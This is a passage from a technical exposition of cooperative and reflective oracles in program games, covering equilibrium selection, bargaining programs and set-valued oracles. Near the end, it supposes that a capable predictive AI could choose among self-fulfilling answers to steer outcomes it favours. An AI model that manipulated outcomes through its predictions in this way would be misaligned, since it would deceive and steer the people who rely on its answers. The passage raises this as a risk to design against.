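Garrabrant agreed with the commenter and said that the group had not found a good solution. The introduction to the series already calls this notion of dependence "clunky". One alternative would be to look at the functions that programs compute and how their outputs vary with other programs' outputs, but Garrabrant thought that finding a better definition was a hard problem.

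### An infinite chain of players

The argument for finitely many players starts with a group that depends on nobody else, but with infinitely many players there may be no such group. Garrabrant's example has one player for every integer, and each depends on the one before it. Player i outputs 1 with probability rᵢ, which is also its payoff. If rᵢ₋₁ is positive, rᵢ must be half of it, and if rᵢ₋₁ is 0, rᵢ can be any probability.

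A program can behave this way by drawing bits that are each 1 with its predecessor's probability r, using the same procedure as a matching program, until it gets a 1. It then draws once more and flips a fair coin, and outputs 1 if the draw is 1 and the coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. If r is positive, the program outputs 1 with probability r/2. If r is 0, it never draws a 1 and so never halts, and the oracle may complete it with any probability.

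In a consistent outcome, either every probability is 0, or some player is the first with a positive probability and the probabilities halve from there on. There must be a first such player, because the probabilities double at each step back and would otherwise eventually exceed 1.

Each of these outcomes has a stratified improvement for some player. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability and outputs 1 with certainty, so player 6 has probability 1/2 and player 7 has 1/4. The chain could start with player 4 instead, whose probability would rise from 0 to 1. Player 5 would fall to 1/2 and every later player's payoff would halve, but player 4 does not depend on any of them. The same argument applies to player 3, and so on without end. No outcome, and so no reflective oracle, is stratified Pareto optimal for every player.

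Garrabrant therefore uses a weaker notion. An outcome is *almost stratified Pareto optimal* for a player if it is a limit of outcomes that are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. Starting the chain with certainty at player −10, then −100, then −1,000, and so on gives a sequence of outcomes. Player 0 comes after every starting point, so its probability is already determined and it has no stratified improvement in any of these outcomes. Its probability is 2⁻¹⁰, then 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and tends to 0. The same is true of any other player once the chain starts far enough back. The outcome in which every probability is 0 is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player.

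The definition takes limits separately for each player. Each player in the chain has some optimal outcomes, but no outcome is optimal for all of them. Once the limits are included, the players' sets have a member in common. A commenter on Appel's version could not see how taking limits would help, since an empty set has no limit points, but only the intersection of the players' sets is empty, and the limits are taken before intersecting.

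To prove that this always happens, Garrabrant first considers a finite set of players and uses the step-by-step method to find an outcome that is optimal for all of them. In the chain, for example, if the set consists of players 3, 5 and 8, player 3 starts with certainty. The outcomes that are almost optimal for every player in the set, together with their limits, form a non-empty compact set. Adding players can only shrink this compact set, and it stays non-empty as long as the number of players is finite. In a compact space, closed sets have a common member if every finite collection of them does, so some outcome is almost optimal for all the players.

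In the chain, the only outcome that is almost optimal for every player is the worst one available. In any outcome that is optimal for player i, rᵢ is positive, so the next player's probability is exactly half of rᵢ. The same halving holds in any limit of such outcomes. If an outcome is almost optimal for every player, the probabilities must therefore halve at every step, and because the chain has no first player, this is possible only if they are all 0. Every other consistent outcome is better for some players and worse for none.

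Garrabrant acknowledges that the weakening may seem unnatural, but regards it as the most one could hope for. The players' responses and payoffs depend more or less continuously on the state of the game, so a notion of improvement should also hold under small changes to the outcome. Here it does not, because outcomes arbitrarily close to all zeros are optimal for any given player. The problem also disappears if the chain has a first player that is free to choose its probability, because that player outputs 1 with certainty, which determines everyone else's probability.

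### Theorems about oracles

Garrabrant's posts describe choosing among the players' strategies. Appel moved the argument to the space of reflective oracles and represented each player as two programs. One produces the player's move, and the other computes its utility. The player's payoff is the probability that the utility program outputs 1. This program must halt with probability 1 whichever oracle it uses, which ensures that payoffs vary continuously with the oracle's answers. The argument about limits depends on this continuity.

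Appel's Theorem 1 concerns groups of players who all depend on each other. Such a group is *well-founded* if it has finitely many members and depends on no outside players except those in other well-founded groups. Any self-contained game with finitely many players qualifies. According to the theorem, some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for every player, and fully optimal for every player in a well-founded group. Appel calls this a *strong cooperative oracle*; a weak one need only be almost optimal for every player. The proof sketch first restricts the reflective oracles to those optimal for the well-founded groups, then applies the compactness argument to them.

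Theorem 2 connects these oracles to ordinary games. Its conditions are that

- the game has finitely many players, each with finitely many possible moves;
- the players query the oracle about each other and about nobody else;
- they halt with probability 1;
- each player's strategy is a continuous function of everyone's probabilities.

Under these conditions, for every member of the equilibrium set, some reflective oracle makes the players play it. By Corollary 2, for every efficient member, some strong cooperative oracle does so. If the set has several efficient members, different strong cooperative oracles can therefore make the players play different ones.

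Appel omitted the proofs because they were long and offered to post them if readers were interested. Garrabrant had planned a post with the definition and existence proof, but stopped writing the series because a co-author was preparing a formal paper. When Anthony DiGiovanni asked a few years later whether anyone had written the paper, Garrabrant replied with a link to Appel's post.

### The continuity condition

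Continuity is the most restrictive condition in Theorem 2, because best-response agents do not satisfy it. In Matching Pennies, the best reply jumps between heads and tails as the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. To approximate this, a continuous strategy would have to shift very quickly around that point.

Appel tried to remove the condition by letting the choice of oracle supply a player's permitted responses. This works for a player who faces the program Coin and does the opposite of the oracle's answer at 1/2, but it fails for the three-move player described earlier, whose mixtures under different oracles do not form a convex set.

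This leaves two ways to define that player's permitted responses, and neither works. If they are exactly the mixtures that oracles can produce, Kakutani's theorem does not apply. Adding the missing mixtures makes the set convex, but then the equilibrium set contains outcomes that no oracle produces, and the conclusion of Theorem 2 is false. Appel concluded that the continuity condition must stay until someone finds another interpretation of a convex set of responses.

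Theorem 2 is unnecessary for best-response agents, because Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved by other means that every Nash equilibrium of such agents has a reflective oracle.

### Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a reflective oracle leads two best-response agents in Stag Hunt to hunt hare, so that each gets 3. We can change the answers about the hunters to those for joint stag and keep every answer about programs that do not depend on the hunters. Programs in each of these two groups query the oracle only about programs in the same group, so by the extension theorem some reflective oracle has all these answers. This oracle gives each hunter 4 and leaves the behavior of programs that do not depend on the hunters unchanged, so it is a stratified improvement for both hunters. The same argument excludes the mixed equilibrium, which also gives each hunter 3, so every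 strong cooperative oracle must lead to joint stag.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two best-response agents have only one equilibrium, mutual defection. It is efficient among their equilibria because there are no others, so a cooperative oracle doesn't change the outcome. But if two matching programs cooperate with any probability below 1, an oracle that leads them to cooperate with certainty is a stratified improvement for both.

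| Players | Payoffs with any reflective oracle | Payoffs with a strong cooperative oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | 1 each |
| Matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Any equal payoffs from 1 to 3 | 3 each |
| Best-response agents in Stag Hunt | 3 each or 4 each | 4 each |
| Best-response agents with different programs in Chicken | −0.1 each, or −1 and 1 | −0.1 each, or −1 and 1 |

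The results for the first three rows do not depend on Appel's unpublished proofs. Those proofs matter for the claim that a single oracle can do equally well for all programs at once, including players who depend on other games.

The last row uses the first version of Chicken, in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve. Both drivers would prefer this outcome to the mixed equilibrium, but it is not in the equilibrium set. Each of the other two equilibria gives one driver −1, so neither improves on the mixed equilibrium for both drivers, and a cooperative oracle may choose the mixed equilibrium. An outcome that is efficient within the equilibrium set can therefore be inefficient in the game as a whole.

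In Stag Hunt, a cooperative oracle also removes two problems that arise with arbitrary reflective oracles. If several pairs of hunters run slightly different versions of the same programs, each pair is a self-contained game, and all of them hunt stag. Two hunters who use different oracles also both hunt stag if both oracles are strongly cooperative, since each hunter correctly expects the other to do so. But drivers in Chicken can still crash if they use different cooperative oracles.

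### Reaching an efficient outcome by elimination

An algorithm that finds Nash equilibria might return an inefficient one. Appel's *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure meant to reach an efficient outcome, based on an idea that had circulated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The players revise their programs in rounds until only one small region of outcomes remains.

The procedure divides the space of strategies into small cells. A player rules out a cell if its program would not play its part in any outcome in the cell. In each round, the procedure randomly assigns the cells already ruled out to the players. Each player must then adopt a program that rules out its assigned cells and whose responses still meet Kakutani's conditions. The new program may rule out more cells, but only in order of preference, starting with the remaining cell the player likes least. Players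 rank cells by their own payoff at the cell's centre and break ties in favour of Pareto improvements.

The last remaining cell is Pareto efficient among the cells. Every player would have ranked a Pareto improvement above it, so no player could have eliminated the improvement first. The process also cannot get permanently stuck. If two or more cells remain, at least one player's strategy differs among them, and with a suitable assignment of responsibilities, that player can rule out its least favourite cell while another stays open.

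For example, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two ranges of strategies, above and below a 1/2 probability of cooperating, with centres at 3/4 and 1/4. At the centres of the cells, each player gets 2.5 if both mostly cooperate and 1.5 if both mostly defect. If only one mostly cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. Each player can first rule out the cell where it gets 1, and one of them can then rule out the cell where both mostly defect, leaving the cell that gives both 2.5. But if only the first player eliminates cells, it can remove the ones where it gets 1, 1.5 and 2.5, in that order. The remaining cell gives the first player 3 and the second 1, and is also efficient.

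A commenter found a flaw in using cell centres. Suppose the procedure ends at a cell whose centre gives three players 2, 2 and 3. The centre of another cell might give them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, while a point close to that centre gives 100, 100 and exactly 3. That point is much better for two players and no worse for the third, but the procedure can miss it because the centre is slightly worse for the third player. Smaller cells reduce the error in the third player's payoff but need not reduce what the other two lose. Appel accepted the objection and set out to prove a weaker guarantee, that with small enough cells the procedure ends close to an outcome that no alternative improves on for every player at once.

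## Exploitation and bargaining under a cooperative oracle

A cooperative oracle picks an efficient outcome from those the players' programs allow. A player can therefore try to influence the result by submitting a program that excludes outcomes the other player would prefer. The players then compete over which programs to submit, and this competition has many equilibria by the folk theorem for program games.

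### Undercutting a matching program

Under a cooperative oracle, two programs that each match the other's probability of cooperating will cooperate with certainty in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 3 each. Suppose one programmer tries to do slightly better by switching to a program that cooperates a little less often than its opponent. If the matching program cooperates with probability x, the new program cooperates with probability max(x − ε, 0), where ε > 0. The matching program must cooperate with the same probability as the new one, so x = max(x − ε, 0), which is true only if x = 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only fixed point, however small ε is, and each player gets 1.

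The matching program could keep some cooperation by tolerating a small shortfall. For example, it could cooperate with a probability 0.1 higher than its opponent's, up to a maximum of 1, as Garrabrant's version of NicerBot does.

| Opponent undercuts by | Tolerant program cooperates | Opponent cooperates | Tolerant program's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3 | 3 |
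| 0.05 | 100% | 95% | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The third row requires a cooperative oracle, because the tolerant program could consistently cooperate with any probability from 0.1 to 1. An opponent that knows the oracle is cooperative will undercut by exactly 0.1. Appel prefers the strict program, even though it loses all cooperation with an undercutting opponent, because tolerating even mild exploitation gives others a reason to exploit.

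Taylor's version of NicerBot is a compromise. With a 10% bias towards cooperation, it gets 2.79 against an opponent that undercuts by 0.01, and the opponent gets 2.83. If the opponent undercuts by 0.05, NicerBot gets 1.95 and the opponent gets 2.15. The opponent still does best by not undercutting at all, but a small undercut lowers both players' payoffs only slightly.

### Rejecting low offers

Appel applies the same idea to the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers to split $100 with a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder whose program rejects anything below $90 gets $90 from a proposer that chooses the best reply to this program. A proposer whose program never offers more than $10 gets $90 from a responder that accepts any positive amount. If these two programs play each other, the responder rejects the offer and both get nothing. No other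 outcome is consistent with their code, so a cooperative oracle cannot improve the result.

Appel's alternative is for the responder to reject low offers only some of the time. Suppose it considers $50 fair. It accepts any offer of at least $50, and rejects a lower offer of x dollars with probability

k(50 − x)/(100 − x),

where k is a number from 1 to 2. The proposer keeps 100 − x dollars if the responder accepts, so its expected payoff is 100 − x − k(50 − x). If k is 1, this is $50 for every offer up to $50. If k is above 1, the proposer loses k − 1 dollars for each dollar by which it lowers its offer below $50. (With k above 2, the formula would give an offer of $0 a rejection probability above 1.)

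| Offer | Rejection probability, k = 1 | Proposer expects, k = 1 | Responder expects, k = 1 | Proposer expects, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 | $33.33 | $48 |
| $30 | 2/7 | $50 | $21.43 | $46 |
| $10 | 4/9 | $50 | $5.56 | $42 |

The proposer never gains by offering this responder less than $50. At k = 1 it doesn't lose anything either, so a best-response proposer may make any offer up to $50. A cooperative oracle breaks this tie in favour of $50, because a higher offer helps the responder without harming the proposer. With any other reflective oracle, the responder needs a k slightly above 1 to get the same result.

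The rule also limits the damage when two players honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer thinks a 60/40 split is fair and offers $40. With k = 1, the responder rejects the offer with probability 1/6, so the proposer expects 5/6 of $60, which is $50, and the responder expects 5/6 of $40, which is $33.33. Together they lose an expected sixth of the $100. If the responder always rejected offers below $50, both players would get nothing.

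The responder would still get more by accepting the $40 once the proposer has offered it, as a best-response agent would. The rule benefits the responder only if proposers can predict the responder's program and adjust their offers to it.

The rule doesn't determine which split the responder should consider fair. Appel points out that a responder who insists on $70 will reject offers from more opponents, while more opponents will take advantage of one who settles for $30. The better choice depends on the opponents. For example, if a share g of proposers offer whatever the responder considers fair and the rest always offer $50, then with k = 1, a responder who demands f dollars, where f is at least 50, gets f from the first group and an average of 100 − f from the second. Demanding more than $50 therefore raises the responder's average payoff only if g is above 1/2. Appel mentions the Nash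 bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, as a candidate for the fair split, but knew of no algorithm that would naturally arrive at it.

### A program for Chicken

In Appel's version of Chicken, swerving is always worth 2, while going straight is worth 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if the two crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and expects 2. If both instead swerve with some other probability s, each expects

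2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s².

This is highest at s = 5/6, where each expects 25/12, or about 2.08, and they crash once in 36 games.

Appel's program for this game goes straight with the same probability as its opponent, unless the opponent swerves with probability above 5/6, in which case it always goes straight. When two copies play each other, any common probability of swerving from 0 to 5/6 is consistent. An arbitrary reflective oracle could make them crash every time, while a cooperative oracle makes each swerve with probability 5/6. Two best-response agents could not reach this outcome, because each would prefer to go straight against a driver who swerves that often. Tossing one coin to decide who swerves would give each player a higher average payoff, 2.5, but the players' separate oracle calls cannot coordinate their moves this way.

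The program also discourages an opponent from committing to going straight, for example by throwing its steering wheel out of the window. Such an opponent crashes and gets 0. An opponent that always swerves gets 2, while the program gets 3. No opponent can get more than 25/12 against the program, so two copies are in program equilibrium under a cooperative oracle. Against a best-response agent, several outcomes are consistent, all worth 2 to the agent. A cooperative oracle selects the one best for the program, in which the program goes straight and the agent swerves.

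### Letting each player define exploitation

The second post in Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* series generalises such programs under the name "nonexploited bargaining". It formalises an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's about cooperating with agents who have different notions of fairness. Each player specifies a *fair set*, the set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the player exploits someone else. The procedure chooses a Pareto-efficient outcome from those in every player's fair set.

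A set of outcomes qualifies as a fair set only if the responses that a player finds acceptable meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. In particular, the player must have at least one acceptable response whatever the other players do.

In Garrabrant's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 each and mutual defection is worth 0. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. If each player accepts any outcome in which they do at least as well as the other, the first player's fair set is p ≤ q and the second's is q ≤ p. These sets overlap where p = q, and the only efficient outcome in the overlap is full cooperation.

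Garrabrant's second example has greedier players. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. To encourage the other to agree, each also insists that for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, the other's payoff must fall 0.1 below 0.8. For the first player, this condition works out as

p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70.

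The second player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The only efficient outcome that meets both conditions is p = q = 23/30, which gives each player about 0.77. The players lose less than a quarter of the gains from cooperation because their demands are incompatible. A greedy player also gets 0.77 against one that only refuses to do worse than its opponent, but it would get 1 if it adopted that standard itself.

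How much two greedy players lose depends on how severely each punishes a shortfall. If the other's payoff must fall by 0.5 for each unit of shortfall, they get 0.5 each, and at 0.7 they get only 0.1. At a rate of 1, the condition becomes p ≤ q − 0.1, which is not a valid fair set because a player facing a defector would have to cooperate with a negative probability. Letting the player defect in that case makes the set valid, but otherwise the player must cooperate with a probability at least 0.1 lower than its opponent's. Two such players can only defect, so they get nothing.

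In the third example, the first player again accepts any outcome with p ≤ q, while the second always cooperates. Every value of p is therefore both acceptable and efficient. The first player might cooperate, which gives each player 1, or defect, which gives the first player 2 and the second −1. An exact matching program would have to cooperate, but with the fair set p ≤ q, the procedure picks an efficient outcome arbitrarily.

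The introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* presents this as progress because each player needs to decide only what is fair to itself, and the oracle does the rest. Garrabrant adds that how a player should define fairness to itself is "still wide open".

### Disagreement between efficient outcomes

Fair sets and cooperative oracles can both leave several efficient outcomes. In one of Appel's examples, the first player wants to go to the cinema and the second wants to stay at home and play a board game, but each would rather join the other than be alone. Suppose an evening together is worth 4 to the player who prefers that activity and 3 to the other, and being alone is worth 1 at the cinema and 0 at home. Each player's program chooses whichever activity the other is more likely to choose, with a rapid shift from one activity to the other as that probability passes 50%.

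Three outcomes are consistent with these programs: both players go to the cinema, both stay at home, or each chooses at random with equal probability. The random outcome is worth only 2 to each player, so a cooperative oracle excludes it. The other two are efficient, with payoffs of 4 and 3 at the cinema and 3 and 4 at home. Both players go to the cinema under some cooperative oracles and stay at home under others, so the choice of oracle determines which player gains more.

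A commenter on Garrabrant's post proposed reapplying the players' ideas of fairness to the remaining efficient outcomes, and repeating this until the set stops changing. The reply was that the first step works because each player can exclude outcomes through its own actions. A player may no longer be able to do this when only efficient outcomes are considered.

The first player could also submit a program that always goes to the cinema, and the second player's program would follow. But if both players insist on their favourite activity, they spend the evening apart. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this kind of failure without an oracle. In its example, two people send AI assistants to agree on one of three meeting times. The first person values the three times at 3, 1 and 1, and the second person values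 them at 1, 3 and 1. If the assistants choose different times, both people get 0. Each person may think the other's assistant will probably give way to an inflexible demand, and so send one that always insists on its sender's favourite time. Both people then get 0, even though the assistants can read each other's code.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose that programs *renegotiate*. A renegotiating program first computes what both programs would do by default. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs select the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they keep to the default. The assistants could replace any disagreement with the third time, for a payoff of 1 each. Neither person gives up bargaining power by allowing this, as long as the other's program does not punish a willingness to renegotiate.

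Under assumptions of this kind about the players' beliefs, the paper proves that each player always has an optimal program that secures it at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1 for each person. The players may still fail to do better, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The result also assumes that a program can tell from the other program's code whether the other program follows the renegotiation template. Unlike a cooperative oracle, renegotiation does not guarantee an efficient outcome, but it works for programs whose inflexible demands would leave an oracle with only one outcome to choose.

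### How elimination settles a disagreement

The procedure in *Distributed Cooperation* also has to settle such disagreements. Players revise their programs to rule out cells of the strategy space until one is left. Suppose the cinema example has four cells, defined by which activity each player mostly chooses. Both players like the two cells where they mostly choose different activities least, so they eliminate those first. The first player would next eliminate the cell where both mostly stay at home, and the second would eliminate the one where both mostly go to the cinema.

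Only one player can rule out the other's favourite evening. Under Kakutani's conditions, a player must have some acceptable response to anything the other does, so it cannot rule out both of its own activities against the same choice by the other. In each round, the procedure randomly makes one player responsible for ruling out the cell in which each mostly chooses its own favourite, and this assignment decides who gains more. If the first player is responsible, it has already ruled out going to the cinema while the other stays at home, so it cannot also rule out staying at home together. The second player can then rule out going to the cinema together, and gets its favourite evening. If the second player is responsible, the first gets its favourite instead.

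The procedure assumes more cooperation than nonexploited bargaining does, because the players must be willing to replace their programs and take over cells that others excluded. Appel argues that taking over a cell is no real sacrifice, because the players could not have ended up there anyway. The players must also break ties in favour of others, which is compatible with self-interest but does not follow from it. A commenter thought this requirement especially unlikely to follow from a more general decision theory. Without this requirement, the procedure guarantees only that no other cell is better for everyone.

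### The missing decision rule

Appel divides the problem of formalising functional decision theory for agents with unlimited computing power into two parts. The first is to find an oracle that leads players to an efficient member of their equilibrium set, and a cooperative oracle does this. The second is to find the program that an agent should run with that oracle.

For Nash equilibrium, both parts have general solutions. A best-response agent maximises expected utility in any game its programmer describes, and a reflective oracle makes the resulting strategies an equilibrium. Cooperative oracles have no comparable rule. Matching works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Chicken needs a threshold of 5/6, and the Ultimatum Game needs a rejection formula and a fair split. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* objects that NicerBot does not look like the product of a general decision theory. The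 same objection applies to all of these programs, because each was designed by a person who had already analysed the game.

Appel wants a general rule that makes agents exploit some opponents as well as resist exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the best choice against the tolerant program is to cooperate with probability 0.9, but a matching program cooperates fully and a best-response agent defects.

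An agent could find this choice by working out how the opponent's program would respond to each of its own strategies, then choosing the strategy with the best outcome. It would also cooperate with matching programs and defect against unconditional cooperators. But the rule gives no clear answer when two such agents meet, because each agent's strategy depends on the other's response, which depends on the same calculation. In Chicken, each would want to go straight and have the other respond by swerving.

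## Selection rules that do not rest on Pareto efficiency

A cooperative oracle requires a utility function for every player, and it often leaves several efficient outcomes to choose from. One could instead take whichever oracle a particular construction produces, use a theory of equilibrium selection from economics, or have the oracle return a set of probabilities so that no selection is needed. We can compare these rules by asking whether each picks a unique answer, whether that answer depends on arbitrary details of coding, and whether the outcome is efficient.

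No rule can ignore the names of actions, return a single equilibrium and give the players high payoffs in every game. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves the game unchanged, so a rule that ignores names and returns a single equilibrium must return one that the swap also leaves unchanged. In the only such equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Each then has an expected payoff of 1/2, although each would get 1 in either of the other two equilibria.

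### Taking the oracle that a construction produces

Leike and colleagues' algorithm starts from a numbered list of all queries. At stage k, it considers only the first k queries and gives each an answer probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. They call such a set of answers a *k-partial oracle*. At stage 1, for example, the first query's answer can be 0, 1/2 or 1. (The paper says there are only two 1-partial oracles, but its definition allows three.)

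The algorithm tests a partial oracle by running the machines named in the first k queries for at most k steps each. If a machine makes one of these queries, it receives a 1 with slightly less than the probability listed by the partial oracle, and a 0 with slightly less than the remaining probability. In the small share of cases where it receives neither, it stops without output. A machine also stops without output if it makes a query further down the list. The test therefore never overestimates how likely a machine is to output 0 or 1. A partial oracle passes if none of its answers contradicts these estimates. For instance, if the estimated probability of a 1 is above the query's threshold, the answer must be 1.

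If a partial oracle passes, the algorithm looks for an extension to stage k + 1 that also passes and changes each earlier answer by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If there is none, it backtracks. The search never exhausts the candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its answers gives a partial oracle that passes at every stage. Each stage has finitely many partial oracles, so the algorithm eventually stops revising its choice at that stage, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle.

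Wyeth and colleagues changed two details. They subtract 2⁻ᵏ from each answer probability, twice as much as before, so the estimates never fall from one stage to the next. They also require the answers about each machine to drop from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises, with at most one value in between, so that the limit has a single cutoff.

Both papers say only to "pick one" of the partial oracles that pass. Suppose the algorithm tries low answers first and gives priority to queries near the top of the list. If Echo's query about itself at 1/2 is first on the list, the answer 0 passes at every stage, so Echo always outputs 0. If the algorithm tries high answers first, Echo always outputs 1. Most other answers eventually fail. For example, if Echo finishes within three steps, an answer of 3/4 fails at stage 3 because Echo's estimated probability of outputting 1 is 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, which is above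 1/2, so the answer would have to be 1.

The order of the list also matters. Suppose two drivers play Chicken, their programs have different serial numbers, and action 1 is swerving. If their queries come first in the list and the algorithm tries low answers first, the driver listed first gets the answer 0 and goes straight, and the other must swerve. Swapping the two queries swaps the drivers' actions.

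A program that plays no part in a game can change which equilibrium is selected. Under a rule that goes through a list of queries in order and gives each the lowest possible answer, two stag hunters whose queries come first both hunt hare. The result changes if we add a bystander program that runs the first hunter's program and outputs 1 if it hunts hare and 0 if it hunts stag, and start the list with the query of whether the bystander outputs 1 with probability above 1/8. The answer 0 is possible only if the first hunter hunts stag at least 7/8 of the time, which happens only in the equilibrium where both hunt stag. The rule therefore selects that equilibrium, although neither hunter's program refers to the bystander.

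This rule gives a unique oracle for a given list and order of trial. But both are arbitrary, and the rule does not guarantee an efficient outcome. Averaging the oracles from many lists would not help, because an average of reflective oracles need not be reflective.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection uses two criteria that conflict in Stag Hunt. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if every player gets a higher payoff in the first. Joint stag payoff-dominates joint hare because it gives each hunter 4 instead of 3.

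*Risk dominance* compares equilibria by how much players would lose by departing from them. With two players and two actions, the measure is the product of the two players' losses from switching alone. A hunter who abandons joint stag gets 3 instead of 4, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who abandons joint hare gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Joint hare has the larger product, so it risk-dominates joint stag. Hare is safer because stag is better only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/4. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but in 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead.

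Neither criterion separates the two equilibria of Chicken in which one driver swerves. The drivers prefer different ones, and the product of losses is 9 × 1 = 9 in both. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not depend on the names of players, so it must treat the drivers alike and select the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver's expected payoff is −0.1.

Payoff dominance also depends on information that a player's query doesn't contain. Suppose each stag hunter receives a gift of 2 whenever its partner hunts hare. Joint hare now gives each hunter 5, while joint stag still gives each 4. But a hunter cannot affect its own gift, so its gain from choosing stag over hare is still 4y − 3, where y is the probability that the partner hunts stag. If both versions of the game use the same utility scale, the comparison machines output 1 with the same probabilities in both.

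Payoff dominance selects joint stag without the gifts and joint hare with them. Risk dominance selects joint hare in both versions, because the gifts do not change what a player loses by switching. Any rule that depends only on the players' incentives must select the same equilibrium in both versions, so its selection is inefficient in at least one. To select an efficient equilibrium in both, a rule has to use the utility functions themselves, as a cooperative oracle does. A program such as Echo has no utility function, so payoff dominance does not apply to it unless someone supplies one.

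### Tracing from an initial guess

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten use a *tracing procedure*, which starts from a guess about how each player will act. At first, every player responds only to this guess. The procedure then gradually shifts weight from the guess to the players' actual strategies and follows the equilibrium as it changes.

In Stag Hunt, if the initial guess is that each hunter is equally likely to choose either animal, both start by hunting hare. As the weight shifts, each hunter responds more to a partner who hunts hare, which makes stag less attractive, so the procedure ends with both hunting hare. If the initial guess gives stag a probability above 3/4, the procedure ends with both hunting stag.

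The guess can depend on how the actions are coded. Suppose each hunter's program lists four equivalent ways of hunting stag and one of hunting hare. A guess that treats all five actions as equally likely gives stag a probability of 4/5, and the procedure ends with both hunting stag. Harsanyi and Selten avoid this by merging duplicate actions first. Duplicates are easy to find in a payoff table, but no algorithm can determine for every world program whether two actions always have the same consequences.

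### Trembling hands

Selten proposed *trembling-hand perfection* in 1975. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of strategy profiles in which every player takes every action with positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in every profile in the sequence. In two-player games, this removes exactly those equilibria in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better.

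For example, suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose A by mistake, A is strictly better, so this equilibrium is not perfect.

The criterion can also remove a good equilibrium. In the variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 3 instead of 4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if there is any chance that the other player will defect by mistake, defecting is strictly better. Mutual defection is therefore the only perfect equilibrium, and it gives each player 1 instead of 3.

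In Stag Hunt, all three equilibria are trembling-hand perfect. A small chance of a mistake does not move the probability that a partner hunts stag from 0 or 1 to the threshold of 3/4, and in the mixed equilibrium both players already take both actions with positive probability. All of Echo's consistent answers also pass this test. For example, if the oracle answers 1 with a small probability ε instead of always answering 0, Echo outputs 1 with probability ε, which is below 1/2, so 0 is still the correct answer. Trembling-hand perfection therefore doesn't depend much on coding, but it often fails to pick a unique answer.

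### What a refinement has to give up

Two sets of axioms each single out the full set of Nash equilibria, so any rule that keeps only some of the equilibria must break at least one axiom in each set. *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2025) uses four axioms. Two require that a combination of dominant strategies is always a solution and that strictly dominated strategies never affect the solution. The other two require the solution to stay consistent when the set of available strategies shrinks or grows.

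*A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) uses three axioms called consequentialism, consistency and rationality. Consistency means that if players would use the same strategies in each of two games, they should also use them when a coin toss made after they choose decides which game's payoffs apply.

Risk dominance violates this axiom. Suppose two players each get 4 if both choose A and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first gets 15 and the second gets 1. The products of losses are 16 for A and 15 for B, so risk dominance selects A. It also selects A in a second game where the payoffs for B are swapped. But if a coin toss decides between the two games, B gives each player an expected 8. Its product is then 64, so risk dominance selects B.

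The switch seems reasonable, since both players prefer an even chance of 15 or 1 to a certain 4. Because the three games contain different programs, one reflective oracle can lead to A in the first two games and B in the third. The axioms show that selection requires giving something up, but the loss is small in this case.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that the oracle should not choose among self-consistent answers. The paper covers AI systems that answer questions without acting, in cases where the answer affects the outcome. In its main example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors read the answer too. Any of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would be correct if announced. Heitzig accepts this influence, because people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn.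 The danger is that a capable system could learn to choose among the three answers to bring about outcomes it favours, such as ones that are easier to predict.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set C of probabilities instead of a single number. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it gives no answer. Requiring only that f(C) belongs to C is not enough to select a set. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 always meets this condition but is uninformative. There may also be no smallest set that meets it, because {0.1} and {0.9} can both do so and share no elements.

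Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition. Someone who hears C may narrow it to any subset and act on that. Let F(C) be the set of resulting probabilities f(C′) for all subsets C′ of C, including the empty set. The oracle must report a set C for which F(C) = C.

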